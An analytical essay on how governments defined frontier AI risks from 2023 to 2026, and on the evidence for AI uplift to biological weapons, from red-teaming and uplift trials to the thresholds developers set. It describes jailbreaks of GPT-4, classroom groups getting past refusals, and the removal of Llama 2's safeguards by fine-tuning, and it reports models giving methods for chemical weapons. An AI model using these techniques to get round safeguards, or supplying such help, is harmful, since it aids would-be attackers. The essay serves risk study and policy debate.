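The G7's code shows what governments wrote when they did not have to narrow the subject. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, as the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) explains, and it sets no compute threshold. The full text, in AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), asks developers to attend to seven risks when they test:

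1. help with CBRN weapons, including for non-state actors;
2. offensive cyber capabilities;
3. dangers to health and safety, such as interference with critical infrastructure;
4. models that copy themselves or train other models;
5. harm to individuals and communities, including bias and breaches of privacy;
6. threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
7. a chain reaction that damages a whole city, community or field of activity.

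The list begins with weapons and hacking, as does Biden's definition, which he issued the same day. Self-replication is the item closest to loss of control. The fifth and sixth items differ from Biden's order by including bias and disinformation in the testing of a model before release. The order dealt with AI-generated content mainly after a model had produced it.

The United States, Britain and Japan belonged to the G7 and also took part at Bletchley Park, so disinformation appeared on one list and not the other because the forums had different tasks, rather than because governments had a settled opinion about how dangerous it was. Anyone who studied only the American order and the British scoping paper would overestimate how far governments had narrowed their concerns.

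### Which harms stayed on the lists

Biden's definition was in force for less than 15 months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He cancelled a number of Biden's policies at once, so the revocation is weak evidence of whether he thought the three dangers were real.

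Trump returned to the cybersecurity risks of AI in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the order as focused on cybersecurity and written amid growing fear of catastrophic AI-enabled attacks. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains the order's text, has the director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and defends government networks, determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The director's judgement thus replaced Biden's provisional threshold, which was based on the number of computing operations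 used to train a model, and a voluntary framework replaced a legal duty to report.

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) gave the same examples of security risks when he explained the name to a parliamentary committee ten days later.

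Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as insisting that it had focused on security from the start. The November 2023 remit partly contradicts Hogarth, because it included bias and misinformation, though he may have been right about how the staff spent their time. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from researchers, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The announcement also omitted loss of control, but this is weak evidence that the institute had dropped the subject. A press release about crime and national security might leave it out for emphasis, and Kyle's assurance implies that the research would continue.

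Two later documents were written to guide testing and research. The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 under Yoshua Bengio's direction, succeeded the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and treats loss of control as a malfunction.

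| Text | Biological or chemical harm | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Disinformation or manipulation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, definition (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, frontier paragraph (2023) | As "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a risk AI may amplify | No, but in the paragraph before |
| G7 code (2023) | Yes | Yes | As self-replication | Yes | Yes |
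| British renaming (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Explicitly excluded |
| EU code, specified risks (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as influence and manipulation | No section of its own |

Bias has lost the most prominence in texts about the most capable models, though discrimination law still applies to AI. Disinformation disappeared from some lists and returned in others as "manipulation", a broader category that includes persuasion by true statements and that a model could attempt without a human propagandist. Loss of control stayed in almost every list, which suggests that misuse did not simply replace superintelligence. Governments still feared losing control, but they now associated that fear with the next model a company might release instead of the hypothetical machine that first inspired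 it.

European legislators also chose a lower threshold than Biden's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took twice that many, so a model trained on that scale would have been exempt from the American reporting rule but falls under the European one.

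## Biological misuse: the evidence available by November 2023

Biden's order and the G7 code both listed biological and chemical weapons near the top, although British officials had just admitted that studies did not yet account for what people could already find by searching the web. Between March 2022 and October 2023, researchers and companies published seven main pieces of work on the subject. Most report that an AI system produced dangerous information, but none reports a trial comparing people who used a chatbot with a similar group who had only a search engine.

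### From drug discovery to GPT-4

The earliest experiment came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for drugs, after a conference asked it to present on how people might misuse its technology. Urbina and colleagues set the company's software to look for poisons instead of medicines. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, describe thousands of the designs as at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

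The word "create" in Tech Brew's headline is too strong, because the experiment produced only designs on a computer. It had no participants and did not test whether anyone could make the substances. The following month, von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. This was an early version of the marginal-risk criticism. An amateur who cannot make the known poisons gains little from a list of new ones, although a state chemist looking for a substance that inspectors would not recognise might gain more. The researchers who ran the experiment also briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

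OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023 alongside the model, a general-purpose chatbot. More than 50 experts had helped OpenAI look for many kinds of risk before release. The card's three pages on weapons describe tests of whether the model could supply information to people seeking to develop or acquire them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) describes the results as rarely alarming in themselves, but testers could trick the model into doing things its designers had tried to prevent.

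The card also contains the only comparison with search engines in any of the seven works. According to OpenAI, testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and search engines and finished their research faster with GPT-4. In some cases it saved them several hours without losing accuracy. This is weak evidence of uplift. The testers chose the questions themselves, and experts can spot a chatbot's mistakes that would mislead a beginner. Saving a few hours matters little if the laboratory work takes months. OpenAI added that the testers had not tried to assess how likely anyone was to use the model to develop such weapons.

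*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, April 2023) described a system that used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments. The system could search the web, read equipment manuals, write and run code, and control a liquid-handling robot. In a harmless test, it planned two standard reactions, corrected an error in its own code, and used the robot to carry out the reactions. Chemical analysis confirmed that both had worked.

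Boiko and colleagues then gave the system 11 prompts asking for illegal drugs or chemical weapons. It offered a method for four and refused the other seven, five of them only after looking up the substance. The researchers carried out none of these methods in a laboratory and did not compare the system with a person using a search engine. "Frontier AI Regulation" therefore overstated the result when it described the model as carrying out workable methods for such substances. The experiment shows that the system's refusals were unreliable and that it could carry out ordinary chemistry once professional chemists had built and equipped it.

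### A classroom exercise and a classification

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the experiment on biological weapons that others cited most, a one-hour exercise in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, made up of instructors and students without scientific training, asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that experts already considered threats, pointed to published laboratory methods, and suggested ways to obtain materials and professional help. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

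No group worked without chatbots for comparison. Participants could also use search engines, so it is unclear which tool supplied what. Soice and colleagues called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise", without replicated prompts or detailed records. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, but they attributed this more to the lack of publicly known viruses suited to the purpose than to any weakness in the chatbots. They concluded in the abstract that once scientists credibly identify such viruses, chatbots will put them within reach of many people, including some with no laboratory experience. The participants did no laboratory work during the hour-long exercise, so it could not support that conclusion.

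They recommended that outside experts test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and that companies screen all orders for synthetic DNA. They estimated that removing less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk.

The same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished two dangers that other authors had treated as one. Language models such as GPT-4 might make existing methods accessible to more people. Biological design tools, programs trained on biological data to help design proteins and other agents, might let skilled groups or states make something worse than anything in nature. Sandbrink did not test either possibility experimentally. Biden's order later set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological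 sequences, which is consistent with this distinction, though its drafters may not have read the paper.

Sandbrink used past failures to show where a chatbot might help. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons and failed, perhaps partly because its chief scientist misunderstood a basic point that ChatGPT could explain in June 2023. Sandbrink acknowledged that the cult also failed for other reasons. He also discussed tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. A chatbot might pass on small adjustments to a procedure that an experienced colleague could put into words, but it would probably do little for manual skills such as handling a pipette.

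In the December 2023 revision of his article, Sandbrink noted that the MIT exercise had no group searching the internet and that it was still unclear whether chatbots taught dangerous subjects better than search engines. He called the risks he had described "still largely speculative". According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, his two categories have since begun to merge as AI agents learn to operate design tools for their users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

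### Anthropic's private tests

Anthropic probably had the most relevant evidence of the summer, but published almost none of it. On 26 July it summarised its tests in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful biological information from its model. They worked without the monitoring that applied to public users.

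The experts found that the best models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most areas they studied but not in others, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could let them do some tasks they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

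This was a claim about marginal risk, but it rested on expert judgement. In the same report, Anthropic said that comparing the model with a search engine would be a very important future experiment. Specialists know which facts are hard to find, so their opinion is some evidence. But nobody outside the company and those it briefed could check what the model had said, how often it was wrong, or how the experts had decided that a search would have been slower.

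The day before the report appeared, Anthropic's chief executive described the findings to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps towards a biological attack required knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks. Existing AI systems could fill in some of these steps, he said, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from current progress, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

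Amodei divided the dangers of AI by when he expected them. Bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation were already present or imminent. Large-scale misuse, especially of biology, would follow in two to three years. Loss of control, including a possible threat to humanity, would come later, as systems gained more autonomy. He asked the senators to concentrate on large-scale misuse. He wanted tighter control of chips and trained models, public money for research on measurement, and compulsory safety tests for new models, with misuse for weapons as the tests' top priority.

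Amodei's testimony also included a reason for this emphasis unrelated to the biology tests. He said that long-term risks were hard to make policy about because they were abstract and distant, and he thought it might be best to approach them through more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". He saw biological misuse as both a danger in itself and preparation for dealing with loss of control.

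The evidence therefore supports both explanations for the change of emphasis in 2023. Anthropic had been testing since about the start of the year and had already briefed US officials and research institutes, so unpublished evidence could have influenced people before July. But Amodei also openly preferred a subject on which legislators could act. He still disclosed the larger fear, telling the senators that he had signed the statement on extinction. In a later post, Anthropic explained that it had made biological weapons a major initial focus of its evaluations because of its assessment of the potential consequences.

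### Removing a model's safeguards

In October, two of the researchers behind the MIT exercise and seven other colleagues reported a larger one in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They asked what would happen if a developer published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone could modify the model. Seventeen people, from complete beginners in biology to graduate students, pretended to be terrorists seeking the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose that virus partly because most people now have some immunity to related strains.

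The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One had Meta's safeguards, and the other had been trained further to remove them. The researchers told participants to state their intentions openly, so that the first version's refusals could represent those of a well-protected future model. The first version almost always refused, while the second nearly always tried to help. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the original model.

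No participant obtained all the information needed to get the virus in one to three hours, although one came very close. False statements and invented references wasted much of the participants' time. The researchers reported that the modified model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise its errors, which a beginner usually cannot do.

Gopal and colleagues compared two models, but participants could search the web throughout, and no group used web search alone. The comparison therefore measures how much information the safeguards blocked, but not how much the model adds to a search engine. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that safeguards do not last once a model's weights are released. The researchers wrote that existing models were arguably not yet dangerous enough to make open release a mistake, but that future ones would be. They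 wanted developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it.

The table gives the design of each work and the 2023 texts that it came early enough to inform.

| Date | Work | Type of system | Participants | Control group | Texts that could have used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Urbina and colleagues | Specialised drug-discovery model | None | None | All |
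| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | More than 50 experts, across all risks | None, though testers also tried search engines | All from May onwards |
| April 2023 | Boiko and colleagues | GPT-4 with laboratory tools | None (11 prompts) | None | All from May onwards |
| June 2023 | Soice and colleagues | GPT-4 and other chatbots | 9 to 12 | None | Both blueprints, Security Council debate, US order, G7 code, Bletchley texts |
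| June 2023 | Sandbrink | Chatbots and design tools | None (no experiment) | None | The same |
| July 2023 | Anthropic and Amodei | Anthropic's own model | Experts, number not given | None reported | August blueprint, US order, G7 code, Bletchley texts |
| October 2023 | Gopal and colleagues | Two versions of Llama 2 | 17 | None without a model | US order, G7 code and Bletchley texts, if drafters saw it in time |

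### The marginal-risk criticism

Neither the MIT exercise nor the October experiment reported how people did without a chatbot, just as the headline in the invented example reported the 26 successes with a chatbot but not the 20 without one. Their results would look much the same whether the chatbots had added a great deal to a web search or nothing.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this case at length in late 2023, in *Propaganda or science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay applies two tests to the sources on biological risk cited in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The first is whether a would-be attacker could easily get the same information elsewhere. If an encyclopaedia explains how to make gunpowder, stopping a chatbot from doing so achieves little. The second is whether lack of information is what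 stops attackers. Physics textbooks do not enable anyone to build a nuclear bomb, because the main obstacle is getting the refined uranium.

The essay concludes that none of the sources passes. The policy paper cited the MIT exercise as evidence that chatbots could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, although the exercise had no comparison group. The paper also cited Sandbrink on what future models might do, but the citation did not show how tentative he was. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence available, but objected that outsiders could not see the data behind them.

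On the second test, 1a3orn argued that if other obstacles make up 99.9 per cent of the difficulty, a chatbot can remove only the remaining 0.1 per cent. But an attacker has to complete every step, so help with one can matter even when another is much harder. Suppose that one in 20 of the people who succeed at planning can also do the laboratory work. If a chatbot raises the number of successful planners from 20 to 26, the number who complete both steps rises on average from 1 to 1.3. The total is still low, but it has grown by 30 per cent. This assumes that the six extra planners are as skilled in the laboratory as the first 20. People who needed a chatbot to make a plan are probably less skilled, and if none of the six could do the laboratory work, the chatbot would have added nothing. None of the seven works measured this.

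1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had supported much of this research, and suggested that it might have got the results it wanted. The evidence for that suggestion is thin. Sandbrink had a grant from Open Philanthropy and still called the risks speculative. One commenter also pointed to research it had funded that reached the opposite conclusion about AI and biological weapons. The lack of comparison groups is a flaw regardless of who funded the research.

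A co-author of the October experiment replied that some of the essay's criticisms were justified. The team agreed that, because the experiment had no comparison group using Google, it did not show that the open models available at the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

Press coverage was often less careful. Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the drug-discovery experiment, observed with Littlewood and colleagues (2024) that many headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious person.

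### Acting before there is proof

Several commenters on the essay replied that 1a3orn was attacking a claim serious authors had not made. The policy paper states in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are too risky. On this view, governments should act because models are improving quickly, and a trial showing that today's model adds nothing would be weak evidence about the next one. Governments also need time to set up tests, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Sandbrink called the risks speculative but thought it "prudent" to take precautions because capabilities might advance fast.

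Amodei quantified that speed for the Senate. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year, or between about 30-fold and 400-fold over two years. The figures support his claim that models would improve a great deal, but they do not show how much a model must improve to help a beginner make a pathogen, which no published study had measured.

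A later LessWrong essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, estimates that releasing the weights of a model able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19. It puts that pandemic's toll at about 30 million deaths and the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. An added chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires a larger probability or a deadlier pandemic. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

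Calculations like this show why a government can act before an attack, or even before a conclusive trial. Uplift still matters, because the estimate applies only to models that already help amateurs significantly. The argument is strongest for measures that are inexpensive or useful anyway, such as testing models and screening DNA orders, and weaker for a permanent ban on open models, which would also hinder medical research somewhat. Some commenters worried that regulators would keep such a ban in place even if later tests were reassuring.

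The precautionary case still needs some possible result that would count against it. Amodei's testimony allows for one because he gave a date.

### A forecast that someone could check

Amodei testified in July 2023, so his two to three years end between July 2025 and July 2026. He forecast a "substantial risk" that AI systems would be able to fill in every missing piece if nobody added safeguards. The absence of an attack by 2026 would therefore not prove him wrong. A trial in which a public chatbot refused to help would not prove him wrong either, because it would test the safeguards.

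A fair test would give beginners a model from 2025 or 2026 with its safeguards removed, and similar beginners only the internet. Both groups would attempt harmless versions of all the difficult steps, including the laboratory work. If the first group did no better, or still failed at an essential step, that would count against the forecast. Anthropic later ran small controlled studies of its own. According to *Strategic warning for AI risk*, one found that a newer model helped beginners somewhat, but even the best plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

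## Biological misuse: the controlled trials that followed

In January 2024, almost three months after the Bletchley Park summit, researchers published the first two full trials comparing people who used a chatbot with people who had only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND Corporation trial in which teams planned imaginary attacks. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reported a trial in which experts and students completed written tasks. Two years later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which beginners did laboratory work.

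### How a controlled trial works

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers give everyone the same task and internet access, then randomly choose who may also use a model. Random assignment means that only the model and chance separate the groups. If participants chose for themselves, those who used the model might also be more able or determined. Ideally, the graders do not know who had the model.

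Researchers then usually calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they observed if the model made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In the invented example of 26 successes against 20, the p-value was about one in three. A high p-value means chance could easily have produced the gap, but many small trials give high p-values even when the thing they test works. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 or 90 per cent.

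| Trial | Models | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | 12 teams of three: eight with a model, four without | Plan an attack over seven weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students, half of each with the model | Complete five written tasks in up to five hours |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models from three companies | 153 beginners: 77 with models, 76 without | Do laboratory work over eight weeks |

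### RAND's teams

Each RAND team played one of four kinds of attacker, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. Most teams had someone with experience of biology and someone who knew how to use language models. Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9, four judging the biology and four the operation. An attack fails if either part fails, so RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for its operation and 1 for its biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

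Plans made with a model scored 3.30 on average and plans made without one scored 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an attacker to use. The control group had only four teams, so the estimate of the difference is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data), calculated from the published scores, runs from 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

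The models also had their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its answers needed a lot of fact-checking. The result therefore applies to the models as companies offered them in 2023, and is weaker evidence about models whose safeguards have been removed.

RAND added three teams outside the main comparison. Two had little experience of biology or language models, so they were the closest to the amateurs in the 2023 warnings. Both had access to a model, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. RAND had no similar team without a model, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots helped them. The third extra team was skilled at getting round safeguards and scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published papers.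 The judges also didn't formally discuss its plan, whereas the other plans lost more than half a point on average after discussion.

According to Walsh (2024), RAND's January publications concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because the teams had only made plans. The objection is sound, and the small number of teams is another reason for caution.

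### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's trial included 50 experts with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience. Those assigned to use GPT-4 received a special version that answered dangerous questions instead of refusing them. The other 50 participants were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Those assigned to use GPT-4 received the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. A biosecurity company, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

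On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. Some of the gain in completeness may be because chatbots produce long lists of details that a person searching the web would find but not bother to copy down.

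OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but that result depended on a statistical correction. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual threshold, two or three of those would look significant by chance alone, so it used a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each. It disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction. The correction is good practice for avoiding false alarms, but in a safety test, as OpenAI itself argued, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

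OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". This fairly describes the scores, though nobody knew what score would make an attack more likely. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model saved time, although its informal tests for the GPT-4 system card had. However, each task in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes. Participants without the model found dangerous information more easily than OpenAI had expected. This suggested that laboratory skill and access, which neither of the 2024 trials tested, were the greater obstacles.

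### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The first trial was a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Romero-Severson and colleagues. It compared beginners who had OpenAI's o1 model with beginners who had only the internet, but had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

The much larger trial by Hong and colleagues took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They used a harmless stand-in to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. Those with access to AI models could use the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block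 dangerous biology questions.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent; p = 0.759).

Other results favoured the models. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model users finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also compatible with AI reducing success. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,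 which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

In the same statistical model, AI multiplies the chance of completing the whole core sequence by an estimated 1.32, which is also highly uncertain. Multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would overstate the effect, at nearly threefold, because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI.

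A real attacker would also have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and build each task on the last, none of which the trial required. On the other hand, 40 per cent of the participants who used the models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the AI to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better.

### What the laboratory trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Because only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded, a trial of that size could detect only a much larger relative effect.

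A standard approximation shows how large. Suppose the true success rate is 6.6 per cent without a model and 22 per cent with one. In a trial with 76 people in each group, the gap between the groups would vary by chance with a standard error of

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 76] ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

A two-sided test, which can detect harm as well as help, has an 80 per cent chance of a significant result when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 15.4 points, a rise from 6.6 to 22 per cent. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, so the success rate would have had to reach about 20 per cent instead of 22. With either test, models would have had to roughly triple the success rate for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

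Hong and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent. A government would presumably want to know if AI doubled the number of amateurs who could produce a virus, but this trial would probably have missed an increase of that size.

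The null result still rules out the possibility that models turned most beginners into competent virologists, because far more than four of the 77 would then have finished. The result also surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected 12 per cent to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. In an account published by the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. A related survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen the results and one another's answers.

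Righetti's account also helps explain why no such evidence existed at the time of the Bletchley summit. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A team that started such a trial on the day OpenAI released GPT-4 would not have finished before the summit.

### Knowledge on a screen and work at a bench

The results of knowledge tests are much more worrying. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners computer-based biology problems. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that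 had expert scores. Jason Hausenloy, who had proposed a single world laboratory for advanced AI in 2023, co-wrote the study.

The models working alone often did even better, which suggests that the beginners' involvement made the answers worse. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique.

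The usual explanation for the gap is tacit, hands-on knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute its importance. Writing for RAND, whose earlier study had found no significant effect, they point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half succeeded without AI. Assembling DNA, which also required reasoning about sequences, proved much harder than planned. Future models could improve at that reasoning even if users' manual skill did not.

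### What the developers decided

In May 2025, without waiting for the laboratory trial, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution because its tests could not rule out that the model gave this much help, according to a summary of the model's safety report, the *System card*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one test in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some used a version of Claude without safeguards, and others had only the internet. Groups that small can reveal only very large differences. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers,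 including OpenAI, which had run its GPT-4 trial the year before.

In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "High" level of biological risk, as Fortune reported. In July, OpenAI applied that classification to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, so this too was a precaution. In a policy post on its general approach, OpenAI said it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards.

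Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two other thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the first of these models, Anthropic listed two uplift trials, along with expert and automated tests. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons. In the virology trial, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their written protocols, compared with 6.5 for those using an older model and 11.6 for those with only the internet. The second trial asked for a catastrophic scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card, nobody in that trial produced a plan that graders considered both credible and greatly improved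 by the model's help. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It again judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, Anthropic was stating more firmly that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, "has" CB-1 capabilities. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the decision on CB-2 relied heavily on tests that need human experts and are slow to repeat.

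These judgements are based on more measurements than those of 2025, but most of these tested written answers, often by trained biologists. CB-1 is a claim about people with basic training making a real weapon, and the closest public test of that is still the trial with mid-2025 models. By the autumn of 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using models released that year. Anthropic's claim may be right, but it lacks the kind of evidence that would settle it.

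### Amodei's forecast

Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes Amodei's 2023 warning of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems could supply every missing step towards a biological attack, "enabling many more actors" to carry one out. The laboratory trial was under way when the two years ended on 25 July 2025, and it came close to a fair test of the forecast. At that point the models were not supplying all the missing steps for most people, since 73 of the 77 participants with access to them did not complete the core sequence.

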